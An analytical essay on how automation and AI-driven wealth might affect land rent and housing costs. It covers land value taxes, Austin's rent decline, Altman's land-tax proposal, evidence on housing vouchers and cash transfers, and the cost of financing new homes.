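
### When cheap goods raise land rent

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when automation would push land rent up. The model has three things to spend on, which are goods that machines make, the use of land, and everything else. The quantity of land is fixed. A person's satisfaction is

U = v(x) + β log s + γ log z,

where x is the quantity of automated goods, s the quantity of land used and z the amount of everything else, which serves as the money of the model. The numbers β and γ show how much people care about land and about everything else. The logarithms mean that doubling the land someone uses always adds the same satisfaction, whether they start with a little or a lot.

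If land costs p per plot, one more dollar spent on land adds β/(ps) to a person's satisfaction, and one more dollar spent on everything else adds γ/z. People move money to whichever use adds more until the two amounts are equal. Each person then spends ps = (β/γ)z on land, a fixed multiple of their spending on everything else.

The same holds for the whole economy if everyone has the same β and γ. The economy's resources, M, go either into making automated goods, which takes an amount E, or into everything else, which gets M − E. Rent uses up no resources, because a tenant's payment is a landlord's income. So

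total land rent = (β/γ) × (M − E).

If resources are 100 and the multiple is 1, total land rent is 60 when spending on automated goods is 40. Rent rises to 90 if that spending falls to 10, and falls to 50 if that spending rises to 50.

Automation raises land rent in this model only if people end up spending less on automated goods, and a lower price doesn't guarantee that. If the price halves, spending falls by 25% when people buy 50% more, but rises by 50% when they buy three times as much. In one of Song's simulations, each person has resources of 10 and machines become 100,000 times more productive. The rent on a plot rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 if people soon have enough of the automated goods, but falls from about 3.8 to almost nothing if they keep wanting more.

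American household budgets over the last century look more like the case where people soon have enough of what gets cheaper. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' history of consumer spending, food fell from more than 40% of the average budget in 1901 to about 13% in the early 2000s, as farms became far more productive, while housing rose from about 23% to about 33%. Housing spending covers bigger and better buildings as well as land, so these figures are only loose support. Spending on what AI produces could also follow a different path from spending on food, since a person can eat only so much but might buy ever more medical research or entertainment.

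How much land people can use depends on who owns it. Suppose two people have equal purchasing power apart from land, one of them owns all the land, and β equals γ. The owner uses three-quarters of the land and the tenant a quarter. Cheap automated goods would not change that split. If a government taxed away all the rent and shared it equally between them, each would use half. But making land ownership more equal can make access to land less equal if the landowners are mostly people with low incomes, such as retired farmers.

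Song used generative AI extensively, including for the algebra and the drafting, and the paper's AI statement leaves a final check of the proofs to its human author. The identity holds, and deriving it takes only the few lines above. But all the numbers are synthetic, and the paper proposes tests on real data but runs none. The model also leaves out wages and treats the whole economy as one place.

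Sen (2026), in *Austin’s Emerging Momentum is Driven by What Isn’t Being Built*, reports that San Francisco's housing market has boomed since spring 2026, once the AI boom reached a tipping point and there were too few homes for the new demand. Under Song's formula, which has only one place, more spending on AI should lower land rent. But the people who earn that money live in a few places and bid for the same homes, so rents there can rise even if land rent falls in the country as a whole.

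### Making more locations usable

Song's appendix concedes that if higher rents lead to more building, the prediction about prices no longer follows. The formula fixes total rent, so the rent on each plot depends on how many plots people can use:

| Spending on automated goods | Total land rent | Rent per plot with 100 plots | Rent per plot with 150 plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
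| 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A government that expected automation to raise total rent from 60 to 90 would therefore need 50% more plots to keep the price of each plot the same. It could get them by making travel faster or by letting people build more homes on the same ground.

Faster travel helps a great deal because the area within reach grows with the square of the speed. Someone who walks to work at 5 km an hour for half an hour can live anywhere within 2.5 km, an area of about 20 square kilometres. At 30 km an hour, the area is about 700 square kilometres. But a new line can make a city cheaper on average while making the streets beside its stations more expensive. Prices near New York's Second Avenue subway extension rose by about 8%, adding about $6 billion to the value of property there, according to a study by Arpit Gupta, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Constantine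 Kontokosta. The city recovered only about 30% of that increase through higher property taxes.

Zoning, the local rules about what people may build where, can make land expensive even when land isn't scarce. In 2005 Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks found that Manhattan flats sold for about twice what it cost to build the same space by adding a storey, which needs no extra land. If builders had been free to add storeys, they would have done so until the gap closed, so the economists attributed most of it to building restrictions.

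Song simulates how the rent on computers changes as technology improves. In one simulation, demand for what the computers produce is fixed, and their rent falls from 64 to almost nothing as the same machines produce more and more. In another, total output has a cap that technology cannot lift, and rent rises from 446 to 607. Building taller is like improving the technology, since the same hectare holds more homes, and a height limit is like the cap.

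Relaxing the rules also raises the value of each plot, because its owner can do more with it. Suppose a plot for one house is worth $500,000, and its price rises to $1.2 million when the city allows four flats there. The cost of land per home still falls to $300,000. If the city changes the rules on only a few streets, owners may hold out for more, whereas a citywide change lets builders go elsewhere when one owner asks too much. When Chicago relaxed its rules near some railway stations, Yonah Freemark found higher property values and no additional building permits over the next five years. Auckland relaxed its rules on about three-quarters of its residential land in 2016. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated, by comparison with other New Zealand towns, that six years later rents for three-bedroom homes were 26–33% lower than they would have been without the change.

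### Austin

The most discussed American evidence comes from Austin, Texas. Rents there rose by nearly 93% from 2010 to 2019, more than in any other major American city, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Austin’s Surge of New Housing Construction Drove Down Rents* (2026). The city added 120,000 homes from 2015 to 2024, which increased its housing stock by 30%, compared with 9% nationally. The median rent fell from $1,546 in December 2021, when it was 15% above the national figure, to $1,296 in January 2026, when it was 4% below.

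Austin's reforms allowed large apartment buildings near jobs and transit, let builders go higher if some of the apartments were for people on limited incomes, and ended almost all parking requirements in 2023. The city also cut the minimum lot size for a house from 5,750 square feet to 1,800 and halved the time it took to review building plans. Voters approved $600 million of bonds for affordable housing in 2018 and 2022.

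How much the reforms contributed to the fall in rents is less clear. Builders had planned most of the apartments they finished in 2024 before the city ended its parking rules or shrank the minimum plot size. Garden and garage homes, which the city made easier to build in 2015, made up only about 2% of the new homes. The suburbs, which did not share all of the city's reforms, added 214,000 homes, and asking rents there fell by 4% from 2021 to 2025, as they did in the city. The pandemic had also brought in companies and remote workers, and landlords had raised rents sharply. Austin is therefore good evidence that building a lot of homes lowers rents, but weaker evidence about which rules to change.

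The fall in rents reached poorer tenants, even though many of the new flats were expensive. From 2023 to 2024, rents fell by 11.4% in older, plainer large apartment buildings and by only 2.6% in the newest ones. When better-off tenants move into new buildings, landlords of older ones have to compete for the tenants who are left. The pattern continued in 2026, with rents in the older buildings down 11.6% over the year to the second quarter, according to RealPage's *Rents Increase in Austin for the First Time in Nearly Four Years* (2026).

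RealPage puts the average rent in Austin at $1,425 a month, about $400 below its 2022 peak and only $120 above its 2019 level, while consumer prices have risen much faster since 2019. Rents fell by as much as 19% in the year to August, according to a report by the listings site Zumper described in CultureMap Austin's *Austin home to No. 1 biggest drop in rent prices* (2026). The firms track different sets of flats, so the fall in rents is more certain than its size.

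Low rents in Austin have since slowed the building that caused them. The Real Deal (2026) reported a forecast of just under 9,000 completed apartments there this year, 72% below the 2024 peak. RealPage found that rents rose by 1.3% in the second quarter, the first quarterly increase since 2022. A building boom is also ending nationally, and Apartment List's *National Rent Report* for 1 December 2026 shows rents 0.5% higher than a year earlier, after three years of falls.

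Private builders stop when the rent no longer covers the cost of a new building, so in a city that allows plenty of homes, that cost sets a floor under rents. Automation would help tenants most in these cities. If robots cut the cost of building by a quarter, builders in Austin could keep building at rents that would now make them stop. In San Francisco, builders would run out of permits before rents fell that low. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Six Takeaways from America's Rental Housing 2026* (2026) names high construction costs as one reason for the longer-term rise in American rents, along with an increase in high-income households that rent.

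### Taxing the value of land

If automation raises land rent, a government could collect part of that rent with a land value tax, a yearly tax on what a plot would be worth with nothing built on it. The American writer Henry George made the idea famous in *Progress and Poverty* (1879).

Most taxes reduce the amount of whatever they fall on, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Suppose a city plot earns $10,000 a year in rent for its location, and the government takes $3,000 of that in tax. The owner pays the same whether the plot holds a car park or forty flats, so the tax gives no reason to build less. An ordinary property tax also falls on the building, so at 1% a year, putting $8 million of flats on the plot would add $80,000 to the annual bill.

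Landlords would also find it hard to pass the tax on, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay for the location and the tax doesn't reduce the number of homes. Instead, the price of the plot falls. If investors want a 5% return, a plot that earns $10,000 a year sells for $200,000. With an annual tax of 2.5% of its value, it sells for about $133,000, because the buyer pays $3,333 in tax and keeps $6,667, which is 5% of the lower price. Researchers found this pattern in Denmark, which taxes land separately, after a 2007 local government reform changed tax rates in many places. House prices moved by about the full value of the change in future taxes.

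The tax office needs to value the land separately from the building. It can use sales of empty plots nearby, or of old houses that buyers went on to demolish. It can also subtract the building's value from the sale price. If a house sells for $700,000 and would cost $400,000 to rebuild, less $100,000 for wear, the building is worth $300,000 and the land $400,000. A 10% error in the building's value changes the land value by a tolerable $30,000. For a $100 million tower whose structure is worth about $90 million, a 10% error could put the land anywhere from $1 million to $19 million. This makes land hard to value in city centres, where it is worth the most, because they have many towers and few empty plots.

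Altman's essay put privately held land in the United States at about $30 trillion. At a 5% return, that land earns about $1.5 trillion a year, which is the most a land tax could collect. A 2.5% tax would lower land prices by about a third, to $20 trillion, and so raise about $500 billion a year. That would more than cover the $400 billion of new revenue needed in year ten for a quarter of the gain. If buyers had been expecting land rent to keep growing, land prices would fall further and the tax would raise less at first.

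### Why governments rarely use it

A land value tax takes wealth from people who own land when the government announces it, and most households in the United States own their homes. Someone who borrowed $160,000 to buy the $200,000 plot last year would owe more on the mortgage than the plot was worth. A retired person with a $25,000 pension and a house on a $400,000 plot would owe about $6,700 a year in tax. The government could let that person pay when the house is sold, but it would then wait years for much of the money.

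Valuation disputes have ended some attempts to tax land value. Britain introduced taxes on land values in 1910 and repealed them in 1920, after valuing the country's land cost more than the taxes raised. Pittsburgh taxed land at a higher rate than buildings from 1913 but stopped in 2001, after a reassessment sharply raised many homeowners' bills. Estonia is among the few countries that still tax land but not buildings.

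A government could spare current owners by taxing only later increases in value. In the worked example, it would leave the first 60 of rent alone and tax the next 30. This would suit an automation windfall, since owners would give up only gains they didn't yet have. But Britain tried three times after the Second World War to tax the gains from developing land, and each time a later government abolished the tax. Those taxes fell due when an owner developed or sold, so owners had a reason to wait for a change of government. A yearly tax that is due whether or not anybody builds avoids giving them that reason.

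A federal land tax also faces a legal obstacle, because Congress has to divide direct taxes among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example of a direct tax. If two states had the same population but the land in one was worth half as much in total, the tax rate there would have to be twice as high. States and cities could tax land without this problem, and they also control zoning.

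### Altman's land tax and what replaced it

Altman's 2021 essay proposed a national land tax to help finance an American Equity Fund. Each year, the fund would collect 2.5% of the value of private land, in dollars, and 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares. It would pay every citizen over 18 in money and shares. Altman expected companies and land to hold most of the wealth in an economy run by AI, and warned that redistribution would not work if housing, health care and education kept getting more expensive.

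ForkLog (2021) reported Altman's estimate that every American adult could receive $13,500 a year within ten years. Altman's essay assumes that the value of companies and land doubles to $160 trillion, then falls by 15% because of the new taxes. A 2.5% tax on the remaining value would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, including about $5,100 from land. If land prices fell by a third instead of 15%, land would provide about $4,000 per adult.

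At a public seminar on the proposal in 2022, Altman said the economic and policy ideas in the essay were "probably bad" and only a starting point. In the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale calls company values and land "two good targets". Gale worried that people would avoid such a tax by moving their money into gold, art and yachts. This is less of a problem for land than for companies, because when an owner sells a plot, the next owner has to pay the tax.

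Altman now puts more weight on owning a share of AI. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von, "I used to be really excited about things like UBI", and asking instead for an ownership share in what AI creates. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic, he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and favoured public wealth funds or giving everybody a share of computing power. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2021 plan already paid people partly in shares.

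The land tax, however, now gets little attention. Fortune (2026) and the Greek newspaper To Vima both describe OpenAI's plan for a Public Wealth Fund, and neither mentions land. To Vima lists the plan's tax ideas as taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automated labour.

If Song's formula is roughly right, the land part of the 2021 plan would matter most to tenants. Under that formula, land rent rises when people spend less on automated goods, while the revenue of the companies that make those goods falls. A fund that owned only AI shares could then pay its smallest dividend when homes were most expensive. If the fund also received half of the land rent, its income from land would rise from 30 to 45 when rent rose from 60 to 90.

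## Paying people cash or providing homes

A government can spend the money it collects on cash payments or on homes. Suppose it is willing to spend $500 a month on a family. It could offer the family a flat with a market rent of $1,500 for $1,000, or it could pay the family $500. The cash gives the family every choice the subsidised flat does, and others too. The family could rent the same flat and be exactly as well off, or it could stay where it is and buy a car that gets someone to a better job.

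Song gives a general version of this argument. The government gives a household g units of some good, forbids it to resell them, and charges it t in tax. If the good costs q, the household uses x of it, pays p for each of the s plots of land it uses, spends z on everything else and has wealth W of its own, then its choices have to satisfy

qx + ps + z ≤ W − t + qg, with x ≥ g.

Giving a household cash equal to the value of the housing it would otherwise receive raises its budget by the same amount, without requiring it to consume that much housing. A household that wanted at least that much housing is no worse off with cash, and one that wanted less is better off.

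This assumes that the payment doesn't change prices, that the household's choice affects nobody else, and that taxpayers would give as much in cash as in kind. Song also applies it to a good that machines can make in any quantity, which isn't true of homes in a crowded city.

### A guaranteed minimum

If a government wants everyone's housing to meet a minimum standard, cash is an expensive way to achieve that because people spend some of it on other things. Suppose a family rents a home for $9,000 a year and the government wants it in one that costs $12,000. If the family spends 30 cents of each extra dollar on housing, it would need another $10,000 a year to choose the better home. A subsidy of $3,000 a year restricted to the better home would be enough.

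Song makes the same point about a minimum for everyone. If each unit takes resources worth q, guaranteeing g units to each of N people takes at least qNg, and giving each person exactly g takes no more than that. In a simulation with 500 people, a guarantee raised the smallest amount anyone had from 2 units to 5. Total satisfaction was lower than with cash payments costing the same, because some people would have preferred something else.

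If public homes are scarce, officials also have to decide who gets them. They could give each applicant points that nobody can sell. Equal points would give everyone an equal claim, including people who need less space. Points in proportion to need would work better, but they would give applicants a reason to exaggerate.

### Children and neighbours

A parent who rents a damp flat to save money also makes that choice for their children. Porter, Staiger and Tach (2026) studied HOPE VI, an American programme that spent $17 billion rebuilding 262 run-down public housing developments. They used tax records to compare these with similar developments outside the programme. Living in the rebuilt public housing did not raise adults' earnings, but children who grew up there went on to earn more and were more likely to go to college.

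The HOPE VI rebuilding had also attracted better-off families to the neighbourhood, which no single family could have done with a cash payment. This is a good argument for public spending on places, though the programme also moved out many of the original tenants, and some never came back.

Families can also move to better neighbourhoods, but money alone often isn't enough. The main American subsidy for low-income tenants is the housing voucher, which pays part of the rent to a private landlord. Bergman, Katz and Palmer ran a trial in which some voucher holders also got information, financial support and personal help with their search. Of these, 53% moved to areas where poor children tend to do well later in life, compared with 15% of the others. A second trial showed that most of the effect came from the personal help.

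### How much of a housing subsidy landlords collect

With vouchers and cash, private owners still decide how many homes to provide, and they may raise rents when tenants have more to spend. Estimates of the share of an extra dollar of housing subsidy that goes to higher rent range from almost nothing to nearly four-fifths.

The figure near the top comes from France, which extended its housing aid to all low-income households in the early 1990s. In *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, Fack found that each extra euro of aid raised new claimants' rent by 78 cents, leaving them 22 cents better off. Fack attributed the rent increase to how little the supply of homes responded.

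*Housing subsidies* (Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, 2023) tracked French rents up to 2016 by comparing similar towns that received more or less housing aid. The supply of homes with three or more rooms did not respond to the aid, and their rents stayed higher. Rents of one- and two-room flats rose in the late 1990s but not significantly after 2000, and landlords added one-room flats, mostly in new buildings. Tenants without aid also paid more. About 40% of private tenants in France receive aid, and landlords often set the rent before they know who will apply.

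Cuts to housing benefit in Britain provide the same test in reverse. Steve Gibbons and Alan Manning studied a cut in the mid-1990s and estimated that landlords bore 60% to two-thirds of it by accepting lower rents. In *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019) got a very different result for the cuts of 2011 and 2012. Those cuts lowered the maximum rent the benefit covered from the local median to the 30th percentile, and ended a bonus of up to £15 a week for tenants who found somewhere cheaper.

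Existing claimants moved to the new rules at different times, depending on the month their claim had started, so the economists could compare people who had lost money with similar people who had not yet moved. Tenants bore about 90% of the cuts over the following months. If a tenant's benefit fell by £10 a week, the rent typically fell by about £1 and the tenant had to find the other £9.

Landlords bore more than a third of the cut for tenants who had received generous support under the old rules. These included single people aged 25 to 34, whose limit dropped from the price of a one-bedroom flat to that of a room in a shared house. These tenants could move somewhere smaller, so a landlord who wanted to keep them had to charge less. A family already in the cheapest flat it can find doesn't have that option. Brewer and colleagues think tenants' ability to downsize explains the earlier British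 result, since the 1990s cut fell on people with unusually high rents for their household size.

In the United States, vouchers reach only about 2.3 million households, a small part of the rental market. *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (Eriksen and Ross, 2015) followed individual homes between 1997 and 2003, a period that included one of the largest increases in vouchers since the 1970s, and found no meaningful effect on rents overall. Scott Susin estimated in 2002 that vouchers raised rents for unsubsidised tenants in the poorest neighbourhoods by 16%, but other economists doubted this because rents in the cities with more vouchers might have risen anyway.

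Making each voucher more generous does raise rents. A voucher holder usually pays 30% of the household's income, and the government pays the rest up to a ceiling. If the rent rises but stays below the ceiling, the tenant pays no more and has no reason to object. Collinson and Ganong's *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* (2018) studied a 2005 correction that used new census data to raise the ceilings in some counties and lower them in others. Raising the ceiling by $1 raised rents by 46 cents over six years, but the quality of the homes and neighbourhoods rose by only 5 cents' worth.

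In 2011 Dallas replaced its single ceiling on the rent a housing voucher would cover with one for each ZIP code, higher in expensive areas and lower in cheap ones. Families who signed new leases chose better neighbourhoods, as measured by an index of crime, school results, poverty, unemployment and single parenthood. The improvement was about half of what earlier research had found for families who used a voucher to leave public housing. The change had no overall cost because the government paid less in the cheap areas, where most voucher holders lived.

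The lowest estimate is from Finland, which in 2015 raised its housing allowance for tenants of small flats by about €70 a month more than for tenants of medium-sized ones. Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Incidence of Housing Allowances*, found that the rents of small flats rose by about 1 cent for each extra euro, and the margin of error rules out much more than 6 cents. Most of the tenants had rents above the limit the allowance covered, so they would have paid for any increase themselves, unlike most American voucher holders. Tenants also didn't move into small flats in large numbers, perhaps because moving is expensive and many people receive the allowance only briefly. But comparing small flats with larger ones would miss a rise in all rents.

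### How easily builders can respond

The effect on rents also depends on how many homes builders add when rents go up. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of homes grows when their price rises by 1%. Eriksen and Ross quote Albert Saiz's estimates of 1.75 for the average American city, 5.45 for Wichita, Kansas, and 0.60 for Miami, which has little land left to build on.

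Suppose that extra income makes a city's tenants want 5% more housing at current rents, and that they want 0.6% less for each 1% that rents rise. If rents rise by r percent, tenants want 5 − 0.6r percent more housing and builders supply e × r percent more, where e is the elasticity of supply. These amounts are equal when r = 5/(e + 0.6).

| City | Elasticity of supply | Rise in rents | Extra cost on a rent of $1,500 a month |
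|---|---|---|---|
| Any city, before builders respond | 0 | 8.3% | $125 |
| Miami | 0.60 | 4.2% | $63 |
| Average city | 1.75 | 2.1% | $32 |
| Wichita | 5.45 | 0.8% | $12 |

The same payment therefore raises rents five times as much in Miami as in Wichita. Actual data show a similar pattern. When the number of vouchers grew, rents rose most in cities where builders are slow to add homes, for homes near the highest rent a voucher would cover. In cities where builders respond easily, rents fell for the cheapest homes, probably because voucher holders left them for better ones.

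An experiment in the 1970s came closer to giving a whole city cash by offering housing allowances to every low-income household in Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. Recipients had to live in homes that met a basic standard, but the allowance did not grow with their rent, so it gave them no incentive to choose an expensive home. Rents did not rise noticeably compared with similar cities, and landlords made more repairs to meet the standard. Neither city was large or expensive, so the result may not hold for San Francisco.

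### What voters will pay for

Comparing cash and housing programs of equal cost is of limited use if voters will spend less on cash than on housing. Suppose Congress would approve $500 a month for a family's housing but only $300 in cash. A family that values the housing subsidy at $400 would be better off with the housing. The economist James Tobin argued in 1970 that many people accept unequal incomes but still want everybody to have necessities such as food, medical care and a home.

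Federal spending suggests that American voters would rather help poor people with housing than with cash. Eriksen and Ross show that, after inflation, federal spending on low-income housing more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2010, while spending on the main cash welfare programme stayed about the same. They leave out tax credits for low-paid workers, which also grew a great deal, so voters may object mainly to cash for people without jobs. A cheque that goes to everybody could be more popular, as Alaska's annual dividend has been.

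### What people did with $1,000 a month

The most detailed American evidence on unconditional cash comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory. Altman and OpenAI gave it more than $24 million, but it runs independently of them, according to The 19th (2024). From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois, whom the researchers had picked at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income was about $29,900 a year.

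People who received the larger payment worked a little less. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimate in the September 2025 version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the payment reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and work by one to two hours a week. Recipients earned about $1,800 less a year, or 16 cents less for each dollar they received, and their households earned 29 cents less for each dollar. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the payments did not lead them to better jobs.

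This is discouraging for anyone who hopes cash will raise output, but shorter hours are also a way to take the gains from automation, as the 1966 Commission pointed out.

Other trials had different results. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, averaged the results of many of them and concluded that the payments had no appreciable effect on whether people worked or for how long. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that chose recipients at random and published results on work, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest, which had more than half of all the recipients, it fell by 3.2 points. The large pilots deserve more weight because many of the small ones lost track of a lot of participants.

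The $1,000 a month had only a modest effect on housing. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) measured an increase in spending of about $310 a month, mostly on food, rent and transport. Rent accounted for $52 of the increase, and home ownership did not rise. People forget some of what they spend, and a later version of the paper estimates that recipients may have spent up to 74 cents of each dollar, compared with the measured 33 cents. If people under-reported rent to the same extent, the true increase in rent would be about $120 a month.

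OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that by the third year, 56% of recipients had moved at least once, compared with 51% of other participants. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to pay for their housing, often because they had been staying with relatives and could now afford a place of their own. The poorest recipients looked for new homes more than anyone else, but the payments did not significantly increase how many of them moved. OpenResearch concluded that cash alone cannot solve the high cost of housing.

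These results do not show what a universal payment would do to rents. A thousand recipients across two large states are too few to affect a housing market, and some of those who moved may have outbid people who got only $50. They would not have had that advantage if everyone had received $1,000 a month.

### Cash to pay the rent

From autumn 2022 to June 2026, Philadelphia's PHLHousing+ programme paid 301 low-income families enough cash to keep their housing costs at or below 30% of their income, according to the Stoneleigh Foundation. The payments averaged $881 a month, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Why Rental Support Works*. The researchers compared these families with 170 who were offered ordinary housing vouchers and about 700 who received neither.

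WHYY's *A Philly cash assistance program is proving successful* reports that after two years, the families with cash had 75% fewer forced moves, including evictions, than those without help. They could also start using the cash about three months sooner than a voucher, according to NLIHC, a housing charity. Vouchers are slow because a family has to find a landlord who will accept one, and the home has to pass an inspection. Less than two-thirds of families manage to use their voucher, according to Local Housing Solutions.

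Cash can therefore work as well as a voucher, or better, if the city has flats to rent and the payment is big enough. Smaller sums do less for people who have no home. In Good Good Good's *Here's what happened when researchers gave homeless people $750 a month*, one of the researchers says the money did recipients no harm, but a typical one-bedroom flat cost about twice the monthly payment in February 2026. The researcher thinks vouchers and other help tied to housing may get people into homes sooner.

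### Free homes as a basic service

In 2017 the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London proposed that Britain provide "universal basic services" instead of a basic income. The plan, set out in a report by Jonathan Portes, Howard Reed and Andrew Percy, would have added free housing, food, local transport and internet access to the health care and schooling that Britain already provides free. It would have cost about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP. The same money paid as cash would have given each person roughly £640 a year, or £12 a week.

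Housing accounted for about £13 billion. Britain would have built 1.5 million more social homes, which public or non-profit landlords normally let below the market price. The tenants would have paid no rent or council tax, the local tax on homes, and would have received help with their utility bills. Because the plan added homes, private landlords could not have collected the benefit by raising rents. The additional homes might also have reduced rents elsewhere.

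Although the housing part was called universal, its 1.5 million homes would have housed only about one British household in eighteen, and the report reserved them for people in the greatest need. As with any scarce public housing, there would have been a queue, officials judging need, and a large difference between families who just qualified and those who just missed out. Tenants would also have lost a great deal if they gave up a free home to take a job in another city.

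Many people who would never have got one of the homes would still have paid the tax to fund the services. The report proposed cutting the amount people can earn before they pay income tax from about £11,500 to £4,300. At the basic rate of 20%, that would have cost an ordinary worker £1,440 a year. People on modest pay would have got bus travel and internet access in return, which may not have been worth £1,440 a year to someone who walks to work.

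The cost of the homes also depends on interest rates. The £13 billion comes to about £8,700 a year for each home. A government that borrowed £200,000 at 4.5% to build one would pay £9,000 a year in interest, before repairs or heating.

Guy Standing, an economist who has campaigned for a basic income for decades, objects that free services let the state decide what people need. He sees services as an addition to cash, not a replacement for it. Supporters of the UCL plan can answer that a basic income large enough to pay for a home would cost many times as much as their plan, because it would also go to everyone who already has a home.

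### What $1,000 a year buys

The Sanders fund would pay each person about $1,000 a year. A typical one-bedroom flat costs $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, so the payment would cover about 20 days' rent for someone living alone and 40 days for a couple. A rent increase of 5.6% would use up the whole payment for someone living alone.

The payment itself would probably cause little of that increase. In the OpenResearch trial, people spent about 5.5 cents of each extra dollar on rent. At that rate, a tenant with another $1,000 a year would want to spend $55 more on housing, or 0.3% of an $18,000 annual rent. By the formula above, rents would rise by about 0.5%, or $91 a year, in a city that built nothing, and by $46 in Miami. The higher estimate of rent spending would raise the $91 to about $210. Landlords collect far more of a subsidy that people can spend only on rent.

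Taxes would offset some of the increase. Song's model gives a formula for how the price of land changes when the government moves money from one person to another. If the government takes $100 from someone who would have spent $20 of it on land and gives it to someone who spends $30 of it on land, spending on land rises by only $10 at first. Landowners receive this $10 as higher rent and spend a little of it on land themselves.

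The main weakness of a $1,000 dividend as a housing policy is that it is too small. It would also fall behind rents unless the government raised it regularly. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking a basic income to income from capital.

Paying each of 340 million residents $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion. Federal rental aid reaches about five million households, or about 25% of those eligible, according to the Economic Security Project's *Building Affordability* (2026). If the same $340 billion went to the 15 million eligible households without aid, each would get about $22,700 a year, more than a year's rent on the typical one-bedroom flat. But payments that large would push up rents sharply in cities that build little. The Economic Security Project proposes both a cash grant for every eligible household and government financing for new homes.

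At $400,000 each, the $340 billion would pay for 850,000 homes a year. New homes also help tenants who receive no public money. The fall in Austin's median rent after its building boom saves a tenant there about $3,000 a year.

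## What it takes to turn money into homes

*Green Social Housing at Scale* (Baiocchi, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a new flat in an American apartment building costs about $364,000. The estimate starts from industry figures for building a 1,000-square-foot flat and adds 20% to the construction cost for union pay, 10% for architects, surveys and other fees, and 10% for the site. Running and maintaining each flat costs another $7,200 to $8,800 a year.

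The allowance for the site is about $30,000 a flat, which might be enough in a small city but would buy very little in an expensive one. Baiocchi and colleagues estimate the costs of two projects in detail, and both are well above their average. A building of 260 flats in Atlanta costs $125 million, or $481,000 a flat. A 50-flat building in Syracuse, New York, on a plot from the city's land bank, costs about $560,000 a flat in construction and fees alone.

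Governments often own land they could use for housing. In Atlanta, no office knew which public body owned which plot until a team combined tax files, handwritten ledgers and the transit authority's spreadsheets (Haggerty, Bolaria Shifrin and colleagues, 2025, *A home genome project*). The new map showed more than 40 acres fit for development, and the city now has 50 projects under way. San Francisco's regional railway has made room for 4,232 homes on its land near stations, according to the Economic Security Project.

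Waiting for permits makes homes more expensive to build. If a builder has spent $5 million on a site for 100 flats and pays 8% a year on that money, each year of waiting adds $4,000 to the cost of every flat. State and federal agencies can remove some of the delay by overriding local zoning, but the homes still need pipes and cables. In parts of the American West, the water supply for a new house can cost more than $60,000, according to a set of proposals that includes the Federation of American Scientists' *Eliminating the Chassis Requirement to Free Manufactured Homes from Local Discrimination*. Some towns there have stopped new building for lack of water.

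The main ways of paying for homes divide the cost differently among taxpayers, tenants and buyers:

| Method | Who pays | Who qualifies | What residents pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital grant | Taxpayers, once | Mostly people on low incomes | A rent they can afford, often 30% of income |
| Rent subsidy | Taxpayers, every year | People on low incomes, while the money lasts | About 30% of income |
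| Revolving construction loan | Mostly the tenants, with taxpayers taking some risk | Anyone for most flats, people under an income limit for the rest | Market rent or a capped rent |
| Public developer | Taxpayers and tenants | Mostly people on low incomes | A share of income, or market rent |
| Vienna's subsidies | Workers and employers | Most residents | A rent tied to costs or set by law |
| Singapore's flats | Buyers and taxpayers | Most citizen families | A subsidised price for a 99-year lease |

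### Grants and rent subsidies

If a public agency borrows the whole $364,000 for 50 years at 4.68%, the interest rate Baiocchi and colleagues use, it repays about $19,000 a year. To cover those payments, the 15% safety margin they require on them, and $7,200 a year in running costs, it has to charge about $2,420 a month in rent. American housing programmes usually treat 30% of income as the most a household can afford, so a tenant would need to earn about $97,000 a year.

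A tenant who earns $30,000 can pay $750 a month. Running costs are $600, and the remaining $150 supports a loan of only about $30,000. A grant would have to cover the other $334,000 of the home's cost. If the tenant earns $60,000, the rent supports a loan of about $180,000, and the grant can be about half as large. This is why the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *The Gap* (2026) holds that the rents the poorest tenants can afford are generally too low to pay for new homes, or even to maintain old ones.

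Instead, the agency could charge $2,420 a month and the government could pay the $1,670 that the poorer tenant can't, which comes to about $20,000 a year. If the government borrowed the $334,000 for the grant on the same terms, it would pay about $17,400 a year. The costs are close because both methods pay for the same building. But a later Congress could cut the rent subsidy, while it couldn't take back a grant that the agency had already spent on construction.

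Rent subsidies cost much less when the tenant can rent an older flat. If the rent is $1,500 a month, the subsidy is $750 a month, or $9,000 a year, so the government can help about twice as many people with the same money. This works in a city with empty flats, but where no flats are empty, the subsidy mostly changes who gets the existing ones.

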